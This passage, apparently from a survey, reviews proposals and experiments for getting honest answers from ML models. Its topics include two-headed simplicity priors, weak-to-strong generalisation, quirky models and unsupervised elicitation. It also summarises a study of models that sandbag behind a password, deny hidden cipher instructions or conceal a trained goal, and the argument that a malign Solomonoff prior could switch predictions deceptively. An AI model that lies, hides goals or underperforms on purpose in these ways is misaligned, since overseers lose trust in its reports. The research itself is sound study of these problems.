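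| careful | careful | 2,000 | 0 | N + 2,000 | yes | careful labels are harder to predict than simple ones |
| careful | simple | at least 2,000 | under 1,000 | over N + 1,000 | yes | the two agree with a probability above 2^-1,000 |
| simple | honest | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 | no | the large dataset contains caught mistakes |
| simple | careful | at least 2,000 | under 1,000 | over N + 1,000 | no | the large dataset contains caught mistakes |
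| simple | simple | 1,000 | 0 | N + 1,000 | no | the large dataset contains caught mistakes |

Christiano excludes the last three pairs without calculating their complexity, so the figures given here for them apply the same method used for the others. Two of them are exactly as complex as the honest-simple pair, so they are excluded only because their mistakes are caught.

If every assumption in the table holds, the honest-simple pair takes the fewest bits of the pairs that fit. The others take at least 1,000 bits more, except for the careful-simple pair, which may take only slightly more. But if the small dataset recovers fewer than 9,000 of the 10,000 bits, the honest-simple pair takes more than N + 2,000 bits, and a pair whose first head predicts the careful labels has the highest probability. The commenter on Hubinger's essay who asked about designing a chair doubted that questions whose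 answers are certain could recover all 10,000 bits.

The existence of a gap between the simple and careful labels is also a guess. Christiano thinks a gap is most likely if the careful process uses machine learning assistants, since a network can't easily simulate another network as large as itself and would have to predict the assistants' outputs less directly. But predicting the simple labels efficiently may require similar tricks, and then the two heads could require about the same resources. Christiano acknowledges that several of these assumptions could easily fail.

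### The same discount for dishonest programs

In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Hubinger tests the first step of the proposal through a contest. A defender proposes a prior and an honest program that should do well under it. An attacker then looks for a program that behaves differently but does at least as well under that prior. Both may use only programs that fit the training data perfectly.

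Hubinger rewrites the two heads as an output head and a check that returns true or false. The second stage repeats until the check returns true on every training input. In the honest program, the check compares the honest answer with the predicted one. But the first stage can contain any check. The prior counts the bits that state a condition toward a program's complexity, but not the bits needed to meet that condition.

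When a commenter asked why the first stage wouldn't simply contain a check that always returns true, Hubinger answered that this is the ordinary human predictor. Its first stage is shorter, but its second stage gets no discount. The honest program can match it if

$$C(f^{+})\;\le\;\min_{H'}\big\{C(H') : f^{+}\text{ and }f^{-}\text{ agree when } H' \text{ models the people}\big\}$$

Here C counts bits, f⁺ is the honest head, f⁻ is the predicting head, and H′ is any model of people that could fill the gap. The right-hand side is the length of the simplest model that makes the heads agree, which is the most bits the condition can save. The condition saves fewer if many other models also satisfy it. Christiano conjectures that the actual saving is always within a constant factor of this maximum, but he has not proved this or estimated the factor.

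The formula also leaves out the penalty for dividing the parameters between the stages. The honest program needs the parameters that describe people to be set in the second stage and nearly all the others in the first, but the prior may favour a different division. Hubinger calls this the bit-splitting problem. Suppose a weight has to move from 0 to 2 and the prior penalises the square of each move. The penalty is 4 if the weight moves in one stage, but only 1 + 1 = 2 if it moves by 1 in each, so this prior favours splitting every weight's move between the stages. If the prior instead penalises the absolute size of each move, the penalty is 2 either way.

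Hubinger has no satisfactory solution to bit-splitting, but thinks it may not arise under every plausible model of a network's prior. One possible fix is to let both groups of parameters grow as large as they need, with a penalty proportional to their size. He doesn't expect this change to be very difficult.

The composition problem is harder because the discount works against the honest program. An attacker can leave the whole world model to the second stage and use a check that returns true only if the world model is logically consistent, while the output head still predicts what people would say. The check is short, but almost no random world model passes it, so it saves many bits.

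The defender can respond by checking both for consistency and for agreement between the heads. The honest program then gets the same discount for consistency, but agreement has to save another 10,000 bits on top of it:

$$\log_2\frac{1}{P(\text{agree}\mid\text{consistent})}\;\ge\;C(f^{+})$$

If consistency already rules out most of the people who misuse language, agreement rules out fewer additional ones. If this overlap is 3,000 bits, agreement saves only 7,000, and the honest program needs 3,000 bits more than its rival. The honest head can't make up the difference by taking fewer bits to specify, because the first stage specifies it before any check has ruled anything out.

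As a repair, Hubinger proposes a prior with several rounds of conditions. An early round would require consistency, and a later one would use what the earlier round had determined to specify the honest head. He hasn't worked this out in full, and he expects the conditions to be very hard to implement in machine learning.

### When the check contains the training set

The dataset conditioning attack exploits the fact that the check has to return true on the training inputs. Suppose one can predict part of each input from the rest, such as the second half of a video from the first. The attacker uses a check that returns true only if the world model makes this prediction with certainty:

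$$\text{check}(x)=\big[\,P(x_b\mid x_a)=1\,\big]$$

This condition takes few bits to write because it doesn't mention what the training videos show. But passing it on every training video requires a world model that already fits them, so the prior provides information about the training set without adding to the bit count. The condition may determine most of the world model, including how people talk. Agreement between the heads would then save almost no bits, even if the defender added it to the same check. Hubinger considers this attack essentially fatal to the original proposal.

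He fixes this by requiring the check to return true on every possible input and question. The prior then no longer depends on the training set. The training set affects the result only through how well each program fits it. Nobody can test every input, but an adversarial network might search for inputs where the check fails while the main network learns to remove those failures.

The honest program now needs a different check, since people would answer some of the possible questions wrongly. Hubinger therefore excuses disagreement wherever a person wouldn't understand the situation:

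$$\text{check}(x,q)=\big[f^{+}=f^{-}\big]\ \text{or}\ \big[\text{the person would not understand } x,q\big]$$

A commenter had worried that requiring agreement everywhere would stop a network from giving any answer a person couldn't give. The second clause avoids this. For example, the honest head can translate a German phrase correctly even if the person in the world model doesn't know German.

Dataset conditioning becomes much harder under this version, because the attacker must specify which inputs are real before requiring the world model to predict them. Distinguishing real inputs from invented ones may take nearly as many bits as the world model itself.

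Digital signatures can avoid that problem. The training data may contain documents signed with a secret key, along with the short public key that verifies the signatures. The attacker can then use a check that requires predictions only for inputs with a valid signature. An adversarial network that has seen the training set can present those documents but can't forge new ones, so the check forces the world model to predict whoever wrote them, including their language.

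This would be useless to the attacker if the adversary could forge any signature, because no world model could predict arbitrary signed strings. It would also be useless if the adversary had never seen the training set, because the adversary couldn't produce any signed inputs. Hubinger proposes keeping the training set from the adversary as a fix, but he suspects that doing so would make the scheme nearly impossible to implement.

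### People who understand nothing

The all-inputs version depends on a test of whether a person would understand the situation. The test has to be short, because it adds to the length of the honest program. It also has to determine whether someone *should* understand, which takes extra bits to define. If it only checked whether the person gets the answer right, every disagreement between the heads would count as a failure to understand, so the check would always return true and save no bits. Hubinger has no satisfactory solution to this problem either, but he considers it the most likely of the remaining problems to disappear on closer inspection, because a simple test seems intuitively possible.

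A more serious difficulty is that the second stage can produce agreement by changing the modeled people. In one version, which Hubinger calls event avoidance, the honest program's first stage is unchanged, but the model of people is wrong. A correct model would have to determine, for instance, what someone would do after living for a million years. Describing people who never choose to live that long may take fewer bits. The heads then don't have to match answers about such lives, and the mistake doesn't show up in the training data as long as nobody in it is that old.

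The same thing could happen under Christiano's original version, but that version requires the heads to agree only on the training set. Requiring agreement on every possible input makes strange events much more important, and a model that prevents them can save many more bits.

The last attack uses a world model in which the person understands nothing. The second clause of the check is then true for every question, so the heads never have to agree. A network with such a model doesn't fit training data that include questions about people, but it can still shrink the discount. The discount depends on how rare it is for a second stage to pass the check, and a model of someone who understands nothing is very simple.

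Suppose this model takes 50 bits. The condition can then save at most 50 bits, so the honest network needs at least N + 10,950 bits, plus those for the understanding test. The human predictor still needs N + 1,000 bits, so the method has recovered almost none of the honest head's 10,000 bits. The attacker can also fit the training data by keeping enough detail to answer questions about people and leaving out what those people believe about everything else.

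Hubinger considers this problem essentially fatal to the all-inputs version. It doesn't affect Christiano's original version, whose check has no clause about understanding, but dataset conditioning makes that version fail.

A possible repair is to define, without using the model of people, which questions people should be able to answer. A rule that picks out basic facts about the world might be enough. Hubinger's essay is not quite consistent on how hard this would be. When he introduces the problem, he expects an independent test to need so many bits that it would undo the savings, but in his suggestions for future work he says a simple definition of basic facts doesn't seem that difficult. The second view could be right if the rule only has to cover a reasonably large set of easy questions, not everything people understand. Even then, those questions would have to be varied enough to recover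 the 10,000 bits.

### From random draws to gradient descent

Nobody can draw half-trillion-bit world models until one makes two heads agree. Christiano's version for neural networks replaces the two stages with two positions in weight space, an intermediate set of weights θ₁ and the final weights θ₂. If θ₀ is the starting point, he treats SGD as a method that fits the data while staying close to θ₀. With the constants left out, the quantity to maximise is

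$$L(\theta_2)-\lVert\theta_1-\theta_0\rVert^2-\lVert\theta_2-\theta_1\rVert^2-\lambda D(\theta_2)-\log\!\int e^{-\lVert\theta'-\theta_1\rVert^2-\lambda D(\theta')}\,d\theta'$$

L is the log probability that the first head gives the training answers. The two squared distances act as the prior, since penalising a squared distance amounts to assuming a Gaussian distribution. D is the average disagreement between the heads, and λ sets how strongly the method penalises it. The final term contains the saving. Its integral adds up the prior weight of all the second stages that produce agreement, so when agreement is rare, the integral is small and minus its logarithm is large.

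Calculating the integral exactly would require a separate search over θ′ for every θ₁ tried during training. Christiano hopes to avoid this by alternating between small updates to θ₁ and θ′, since a small change in θ₁ should change the best θ′ only slightly. Generative adversarial networks are already trained in a similar way, by alternating updates to a network that makes images and another that tries to tell them from real ones.

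One approximation would update θ₂ by ordinary SGD and adjust θ₁ after each step to minimise D(new θ₂) − D(old θ₂). This moves θ₁ towards settings from which ordinary learning also brings the heads into agreement. Christiano thinks it should be enough to count the bits saved along the path that training actually takes, which would be much easier than integrating over all of weight space. But the bit counts assumed a sum over all second stages, and he hasn't shown that one path would save as many.

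The squared distances also bring back the bit-splitting problem. The total penalty is smallest when each weight moves halfway in each stage, but the argument works only if the first stage contains the heads and leaves out the people. Christiano notes that a penalty on absolute distance would fit his argument better.

Training could also use a stopped gradient, treating the honest head's answer as a constant when calculating how to reduce D. Otherwise, the network can reduce the disagreement by simplifying its world model so that every question has an easy answer. A commenter thought this precaution might be unnecessary because the network also needs a detailed world model to fit the training answers. That objection is reasonable for events in the training data, but it doesn't cover events that never occur there, like the million-year lives.

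With a stopped gradient, the method no longer corresponds to drawing parameters from a distribution, so one can't just count how many bits each program needs. Christiano thought the change made the algorithm look much more likely to work, but he was uneasy because it also made the overall result harder to reason about.

Hubinger samples some of the parameters twice to recover a prior that one can analyse. One copy supplies the values through which gradients would flow, and the other supplies those that the stopped gradient holds constant. A model of people that avoids an event then gains less, because changing only one copy no longer helps the heads agree. By his calculation, this gives the honest program a factor-of-two advantage over event avoidance, which wouldn't be enough against every event. He suspects that repeating the construction could increase the factor, but hasn't done the analysis.

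One step of this construction requires sampling functions uniformly, which is probably impossible with a neural network. Sampling weights uniformly isn't equivalent, because random weights produce simple functions far more often than complex ones, as in the seven-input experiments. Hubinger hopes that an ordinary stopped gradient would have the same effect but gives no strong reason to expect it. The construction also doesn't solve the rocks-for-brains problem.

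### What became of the proposal

When Christiano published the method, he expected almost none of its details to last. He planned to follow it with a simpler algorithm and working code if the ideas proved important. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, published later that year, includes a similar algorithm among its strategies, which penalizes reporters that work with many different predictors. An honest reporter translates the concepts of one particular predictor, so it should fail with a different one, whereas a reporter that only works out what people would say from a video can use almost any predictor that produces videos. The comparison resembles the two-stage prior, in which a random second stage rarely makes an honest head agree with a predicting one.

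There doesn't seem to be a published implementation of the two-headed method, even on a small scale. A first experiment could use the same procedure to look for the second-simplest way to do a task that ordinary training already solves, such as recognising dogs in photographs. This wouldn't need a model of people or questions in ordinary language. Two heads would share one network, and both would have to give the right labels. If both used the simplest method, they would agree whatever the shared part computed, so requiring agreement would save no bits. Two different methods would agree only if the shared part supported both, so requiring agreement could offset some or all of the bits that the second method adds.

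Such an experiment could show whether alternating updates produce the discount, and whether the heads learn two useful methods or some simple check that nobody intended. Testing the heads on images that the two methods label differently would show which method each had learned.

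## Experiments on models trained with mistaken labels

Experiments on existing language models can test whether ordinary training already produces honest answers, without any special prior. Christiano (2021) proposed one in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. It starts from a language model that has learned to predict English and French text but has seen few translations. The experimenters fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller dataset) to answer questions in English about French sentences. The supervisors know no French. They can check answers about grammar against a textbook and answers about word meanings against a dictionary, but they can't check answers about tone. They therefore train the model only on questions about grammar and word meanings, and bilingual speakers then judge its answers about tone.

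The model already uses tone to predict the next word, so a failure wouldn't mean it lacks information about tone. Christiano expected the plain version to fail but had more hope for one that also rewards plausible answers about tone. If someone asks whether the author is angry or sad, a reply that only translates a word is clearly the wrong kind of answer. Penalising such replies leaves both programs that report tone accurately and programs that produce convincing made-up answers.

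A commenter on the proposal objected that every degree of accuracy between these two would also pass. Christiano replied that few inaccurate programs would pass, because staying coherent under more and more checks requires a lot of understanding of what the terms mean. He put the chance of a strongly positive result at about 50%, while the commenter put the chance of a negative one above 80%.

Christiano's biggest concern was that a success might mean little, because pretraining may already favour the honest program. Internet text contains many honest answers about French and hardly any convincing nonsense about it. The same concern applies to nearly all of the experiments below.

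### When a weak model writes the labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the fallible person. They fine-tuned it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. The large model (the student) could learn to do the task as well as it is able, or to predict what the small model (the supervisor) would answer, including its mistakes. They measured the result as

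$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

Each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the large model after fine-tuning on correct labels. A student that copies the supervisor perfectly scores 0, and one that ignores all of the supervisor's mistakes scores 1.

Students from the GPT-4 family nearly always did better than their supervisors, but how much better depended on the task. On 22 standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors and over 40% when the two models were close in size. Results were worst for predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, where students usually recovered about 10%.

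The students also copied some mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that a student's agreement with its supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is only possible if the two share mistakes. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of the test inputs and the student agrees with it on 80%. They must then make the same mistake on at least 10% of the inputs, which is a third of the supervisor's mistakes.

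More training increased the copying. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training examples once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Christiano's warning about mistaken labels applies more strongly here, because predicting the mistakes of a supervisor that is wrong 30% of the time would make up a 9,000-bit handicap within about 10,000 examples. A theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also warns that too much training makes the strong model overfit the weak labels.

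Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them and trained on the same kind of labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model may have difficulty fitting a smaller model's errors, at least with limited data. In early experiments with different kinds of error, students generalised better when the errors were harder to imitate.

Burns and colleagues also reduced the copying by adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when those predictions contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The added term slightly hurt smaller students, and no single method worked on all three kinds of task.

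### A model that errs for one character

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained both programs into the same network. They fine-tuned each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, they trained the model to accept a sum in a "Bob" prompt only if its first digit was one too high. Fine-tuning eight pretrained models on each of 12 datasets produced 96 "quirky" models.

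The next question was what would be learned by a probe, here a small linear classifier that reads a network's internal activations. The true answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same in Alice's prompts but differ in Bob's, so a probe trained on Alice's prompts could learn to track either.

In the middle layers, the probes mostly tracked the truth, even when the model went on to give Bob's wrong answer. In later layers, their behaviour was less predictable. Mallen and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random true statement above a random false one (0.5 is guessing). The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between the truthful and untruthful contexts. When they trained it only on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest, it recovered 75%.

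The average combines very different results, as the same method recovered 92% of the gap on one task and 40% on a set of science questions. Training data also mattered for contrast-consistent search (CCS), which finds a probe without labels by requiring a statement and its negation to get opposite scores. CCS recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when trained on Alice's easy ones, but only 15% when trained on everything, including Bob's prompts. This may be because the mixture contained other features that also separate statements from their negations.

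Like Christiano's heads, these probes are small and read from a much larger model. But fine-tuning changed the models only slightly, and the pretrained models could already do much of the task. The experiment shows that a network can keep a usable representation of the truth while giving wrong answers, but not whether it would keep one if trained only on Bob's labels.

### Labels without a labeller

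If mistaken labels are the problem, one could leave them out. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, describe a method called internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which has a pretrained model label a dataset for itself. It looks for the set of labels D with the highest score

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples}\big)-I(D)$$

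Here y_i is the label of example x_i, P is the pretrained model's probability, α sets the balance between the two terms, and I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both being labeled correct. Without I(D), the search could score well by giving every example the same label.

The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. It also occasionally keeps a change that lowers the score, but does so less often as the search goes on.

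Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama models on the labels. The table gives test accuracy in percent. In GSM8K, the model predicts whether a solution to a school mathematics problem is correct. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions. In Alpaca, the model predicts which of two replies is more helpful and harmless, and in the last task, which of two blog posts a man wrote.

| Task | ICM labels | Reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS probe |
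|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct) | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct) | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | 65.5 (one person each) | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Author's gender | 79.7 | 80.5 (correct) | 77.0 | not reported |

The TruthfulQA result is the most relevant, because a program that predicts popular belief should do badly on a test of misconceptions. On blog posts, people were right only about 60% of the time, so the method brought out an ability that the available human labels would have hidden. The Alpaca result is harder to interpret because its test labels are majority votes of four people. A higher score there means closer agreement with a group than individuals' labels produce.

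On TruthfulQA, training on ICM's labels worked somewhat worse than training on correct labels for an 8-billion-parameter model, and about equally well for a 70-billion-parameter one. The kind of error also mattered. Wen and colleagues made a second set of labels that was equally accurate but had random errors, and training on it gave clearly worse results than training on ICM's labels.

This seems to conflict with the finding that students do better when errors are hard to imitate. The two results are consistent if ICM's errors are mostly on cases the model already gets wrong. Training on these errors would do little further damage, whereas a random error contradicts an answer the model gets right. Wen and colleagues suspect something similar.

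They also built a task on which ICM had to fail. They declared that the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. It finds only concepts that are "salient", meaning that the pretrained model already associates them with the task.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) makes the connection with simplicity priors explicit. It defines coherence as the joint probability that a model gives to all of its answers, and shows that maximising it is the same as minimising description length, with the pretrained model as the prior. ICM's score is similar, but it conditions each label on all the others rather than only on the earlier ones. In effect, ICM searches for the set of labels with the shortest description under the pretrained model.

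The labels with the shortest description in that language need not be the true ones. Suppose the model, given the other labels, assigns each label a probability of 0.90 when the labels record whether claims are true, and 0.95 when they record whether a certain group believes them. Labelling by the group's beliefs saves about 0.078 bits per example, or 200 bits over the 2,560 training examples Wen and colleagues used for TruthfulQA. A search for the shortest description would therefore return labels that match the group's beliefs, and the gap would grow with more examples.

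### When a belief stands out more than the truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested this possibility in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). They took pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one correct and one wrong, and chose one of each pair at random. In one version, the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with the chosen solution. In a second, the chosen solution had extra punctuation, and in a third it had a different grammatical tense. Because the choice was random, none of these features indicated which solution was correct.

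Canavan and colleagues compared various probes and prompting methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when a character's opinion was present. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when punctuation was added, and within 2 points when the tense was changed. The researchers think the character's opinion lowers accuracy more because it is more salient to the model.

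The next test used statements by politicians and others, labelled for both factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers mostly matched the labels for political leaning. When it asked about factual correctness, the answers still matched those labels more closely than the ones for correctness, except with certain ensembles, which combine many probes. Choosing the sign of an unsupervised probe requires some labels. Canavan and colleagues chose the sign that gave the best score, so the scores they report for these methods are, if anything, too high.

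The experiments used a relative of ICM that needs less compute. It repeatedly relabels the data, using the model's previous labels as examples, and had reached similar accuracy in earlier work. None of the experiments included fine-tuning. The results therefore cast doubt on the general approach but don't show how badly ICM with fine-tuning would do on the same data.

Canavan and colleagues also trained a probe on easy examples with known answers, using statements about which of two numbers is larger. They cite Bao and colleagues (2025), who found that truth probes carry over from simple statements to harder multiple-choice questions. This probe too was misled by salient features, but it had one clear success. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it reached an AUROC of 0.87 at telling harmless computer commands from malicious ones, while no other method exceeded 0.75. At least 99% of the unlabelled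 training examples in that task were harmless. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe reached only 0.67.

The methods were also overconfident about questions that have no true answer. On a mixture of mathematics and political value judgments, their scores for the value judgments were about as extreme as those for the mathematics. Combining unlabelled data with easy labelled questions helped only sometimes.

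### Honesty training on unrelated questions

Researchers at Anthropic tried to change a network's output, rather than use probes to read an existing network, in an experiment close to Christiano's original question. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) collected five situations in which versions of Claude make statements that contradict information they appear to have. They then looked for ways to get honest answers without using any labels from those situations.

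One of the five is a direct case of copying a fallible source. Wang and colleagues trained a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions to math problems when the prompt contained a password, and a weaker model's solutions when it didn't. In another, the model follows an instruction written in a simple cipher but denies knowing of any such instruction. The model can evidently decode the cipher, since it follows new instructions written in it, but an overseer who can't read the cipher can't tell that the denial is false.

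The most effective training used examples unrelated to the five situations. In one, a car-repair assistant has a system prompt with instructions to play down dangerous faults. When the user asks whether it has deceptive instructions, the assistant admits that it does. Fine-tuning on such admissions raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt to be honest raised it to 65%. Fine-tuning on ordinary code or web text had much less effect, so forgetting how to lie doesn't fully explain the improvement.

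Honesty therefore carried over only partly from one set of questions to others, and how far depended on the kind of knowledge involved. With the best combination, the honesty rate was near or above 80% in three situations, including the one with the cipher. In the password case, the model recovered 58% of its unlocked performance. Progress was smallest with a model that hides a goal it was trained to pursue. It answered honestly 36% of the time after fine-tuning and 10% with prompting alone. Wang and colleagues aren't sure how much that model knows about its own goal, so the highest achievable rate might be well below 100%.

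Lie detection improved less. Showing a model its own answer and asking whether it contained falsehoods gave an average AUROC of 0.82, and honesty training raised this to 0.88. Linear truth probes did poorly in two early tests, and Wang and colleagues dropped them. Probes did well on quirky models, but those probes learned from questions of the same type as the test questions.

The 0.82 also shows that the lying was limited to particular contexts, since in a different context these models could often recognise the same false answers as false. If a network could turn its world model into English only through a human predictor, it would have no other context in which to recognise its false answers.

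### What pretraining has already paid for

The researchers could measure the results of all these experiments because they knew the right answers and, in most cases, had planted the errors themselves. Canavan and colleagues point out that when nobody has the right answers, an unsupervised method can fail without anyone noticing until the failure does serious harm.

Pretraining also changes the relative complexity of the two programs. A language model has already learned how words relate to the world from a vast amount of text in which people describe things correctly. Fine-tuning may only have to select this knowledge, so the honest head might need far fewer than 9,000 extra bits. Burns and colleagues call this problem "pretraining leakage". They also note that a model may lack the features needed to imitate a smaller model's errors, whereas future models will probably represent human behaviour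 in detail. Both differences make the honest program look relatively simpler in the experiments than it might be later.

So the success of large students over their supervisors is evidence about selecting a concept the model already learned in pretraining. None of the experiments measures the complexity of the map c, which converts states of an unfamiliar world model into human terms. The poem task comes closest, because the pretrained model had no connection between the intended concept and the question asked, and ICM fell to chance on it. A few correct labels would probably teach the preference for poems about the sun, but a translation from concepts that no person has could take far more labels, which people might not be able to supply.

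To get closer, Christiano suggested training a model both to play Go and to use English, then fine-tuning it to answer questions about its games, such as whether a group of stones is alive or what the opponent will do next. Strong players would judge its answers to a category of questions left out of the training. People have written a great deal about Go, so a game with no commentary in the pretraining text might be a better choice. Christiano sets that condition for a similar test with the video game StarCraft. With such a game, the model would have to learn from the training questions how its representation of the game relates to English words, and the experimenters could count how many questions that takes.

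## Whether the shortest program or smallest circuit can be deceptive

Experiments on today's models can miss problems that appear only in much more capable ones. Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, suggests complementing such experiments with theory about the opposite extreme, where the training search always finds the best program under a given prior. If that program can be deceptive, a better search won't help, and the designers have to change the prior.

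Theorists have asked whether the shortest program, however long it runs, can be deceptive, and whether the smallest circuit can be. Weight decay in an ordinary network seems to favour small circuits over short programs, so the question about circuits is probably more relevant in practice. But the argument about short programs came first, and much of the work on circuits responds to it.

### A short program with inhabitants

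In 2016, Christiano argued that Solomonoff's universal prior gives a lot of weight to programs that contain agents with their own goals. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains the argument with the example of predicting what a person will type next. One program simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the whole universe from its beginning and reads off what that person types. The second program may be shorter, even though it needs many bits to specify which keyboard to read, because the universe's initial state could be much simpler than the present state of a room.

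Another program simulates a different universe, with simple laws, in which intelligent life evolves. Its inhabitants work out that their universe is simple enough to carry weight in the universal prior, and that people elsewhere may use this prior to make decisions. They simulate our universe, find the keyboard, and make the part of their own world that the program outputs match what the person types. When a prediction matters enough, they change it to one that serves their goals. For example, if people use the prior to decide which program to run next, a false prediction might get them to run one that the inhabitants designed.

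Until then, the program predicts perfectly, so no data count against it, just as no data count against the robot that goes to corner A throughout training.

Xu argues that a program can predict correctly and then switch without anyone writing the switch into it, which answers the objection that such a program must be longer than one that only predicts correctly. The program contains the laws of the other universe, its starting state, and a rule for what to output. The inhabitants come up with the strategy themselves, and the billions of years they need don't add to the program's length because the universal prior ignores running time.

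Xu also offers the analogy of a version of Python in which programmers must type every letter of a command ten times. Text inside quotation marks is exempt, and Python has a command that runs quoted text as code. The shortest way to write almost any long program is then to type out that one command and put an ordinary Python program in quotation marks. If the modified language had a safety feature that Python lacks, nearly all of its shortest programs would bypass that feature.

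### Counting the bits

Suppose the intended program needs U bits to specify our universe and L bits to locate the data in it. The rival needs V bits to specify the other universe and R bits for the rule that reads its output. The inhabitants of that universe try to influence predictions, and succeed in controlling what the program reads out, with probability 2^-W, which adds W bits to the rival's total.

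The inhabitants also have to choose which data to predict. If they chose among all universes and locations with the same weights as the prior, picking ours would take another U + L bits, so the rival would always be longer. But they have no reason to predict data from the inside of a star. They care only about data that inform important decisions. If such data make up a fraction 2^-A of the total weight, the choice takes A bits fewer, and the rival is shorter than the intended program when

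$$V+R+W+(U+L-A)\;<\;U+L,\qquad\text{that is, when}\quad V+R+W<A$$

The complexity of our own universe cancels, as does the difficulty of finding the keyboard.

Xu estimates V and R from Conway's Game of Life. The shortest known programs for it are 6 to 96 bytes long, depending on the language. Xu allows 8 more bytes for a starting pattern that might lead to intelligent life and 2 for a rule such as "read this cell every so many steps". The total is about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. Nobody knows whether a starting pattern that small would be enough.

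For A, Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior under which a given civilisation's universe is especially short to describe, which contributes 20 to 30 bits. If one decision in a thousand is important, that adds another 10 bits. The sum of 30 to 40 bits is well short of 128, so most of A would have to come from the rarity of data that anyone uses for decisions. That contribution could be very large, since most programs don't simulate a universe and most universes may have no observers.

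But an honest program could save these bits too, by containing a definition of "data that inform important decisions" and choosing only among universes and locations that meet it. If the definition takes D bits, this program needs D + U + L − A bits, so A also cancels and the comparison is between V + R + W and D. The rival is then shorter only if specifying a universe whose inhabitants come to care about important decisions takes fewer bits than defining such decisions directly. Christiano's argument assumes that life evolves from very simple rules and that a definition of importance would be long. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) makes the related point that intelligence has to evolve in the other universe, because a program that could simply contain a specification of intelligence could point to the predictor in our universe directly.

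Wyeth quotes a variant by Wei Dai in which both universes have the same laws P but different starting conditions:

$$K(P)+K(\text{our start}\mid P)+K(\text{our planet}\mid\dots)$$

$$K(P)+K(\text{their start}\mid P)+K(\text{one simulation}\mid\dots)$$

If a civilisation there runs a trillion simulations of our planet, and each takes about as many bits to locate as the real one, the simulations together have about a trillion times the real planet's weight. This assumes that civilisations at our stage of development fairly often go on to run such simulations.

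Wyeth replies that a complete hypothesis also has to specify when the simulators interfere, and that few moments have short descriptions. Fewer than 2^21 descriptions are 20 bits or shorter, so fewer than one in 500,000 of the first 2^40 moments can have one. A predictor that keeps seeing no interference should therefore eventually conclude that it isn't in a simulation of this kind. But this may take a long time, and the possibility could still distort predictions around important moments.

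### How far the objections go

The inhabitants can't see what their program outputs, so it isn't obvious how they could control the output. Xu thinks they could work out which output rules are simplest, since those carry the most weight, and control several of the places those rules would read. In the Game of Life, these might include cells near the ones that were alive at the start. A simple rule might start reading at time zero, long before life appears. But the intended program has the same problem, because the person at the keyboard also appears late. Some large numbers have short descriptions, so a late start need not add many bits.

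Different civilisations would also want different things, so their efforts might cancel out. Xu replies that weight falls exponentially with program length, so one especially simple universe might have most of the influence. Xu adds that if 100 civilisations had equal influence, each could act with a probability of 1%. This would reduce each one's weight by less than 7 bits, and each would get a hundredth of the possible gain in expectation.

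nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, objects that the universal prior is uncomputable, so nobody inside a program can use it or simulate anyone who does. According to one reply, algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency, so understanding a prior well enough to influence it may take much less computing power than using it. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that it holds here. Wyeth adds that the argument may or may not apply to the approximations that real machines would have to use.

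Another objection comes from the theorems that made Solomonoff's theory attractive. A reviewer of Xu's essay points out that with enough data, the universal prior predicts any computable world as well as the best program does. Its total excess error, measured in bits, is at most about the length of the true program. Giving the actual outcome a probability of only 1/1,000 counts as an error of about 10 bits, so if the true program is 1,000 bits long, the prior can make at most about 100 such errors.

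The bound doesn't limit when the errors happen, though, so the inhabitants could save theirs for the decisions that matter most. It also doesn't apply when the predictions affect the world, as they normally do when people act on them. The reviewer concludes that the danger depends a good deal on how people use the predictor, not just on which programs the prior contains.

Wyeth used to reject the argument but now takes it more seriously. Under the universal prior, it is surprising that the observations come from a predictor's sensors rather than a random dust cloud, and the rival program explains why they do. But the other universe would have to be simple, produce life fairly early, and have a lot of spare computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care about influencing other universes. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign "in practice".

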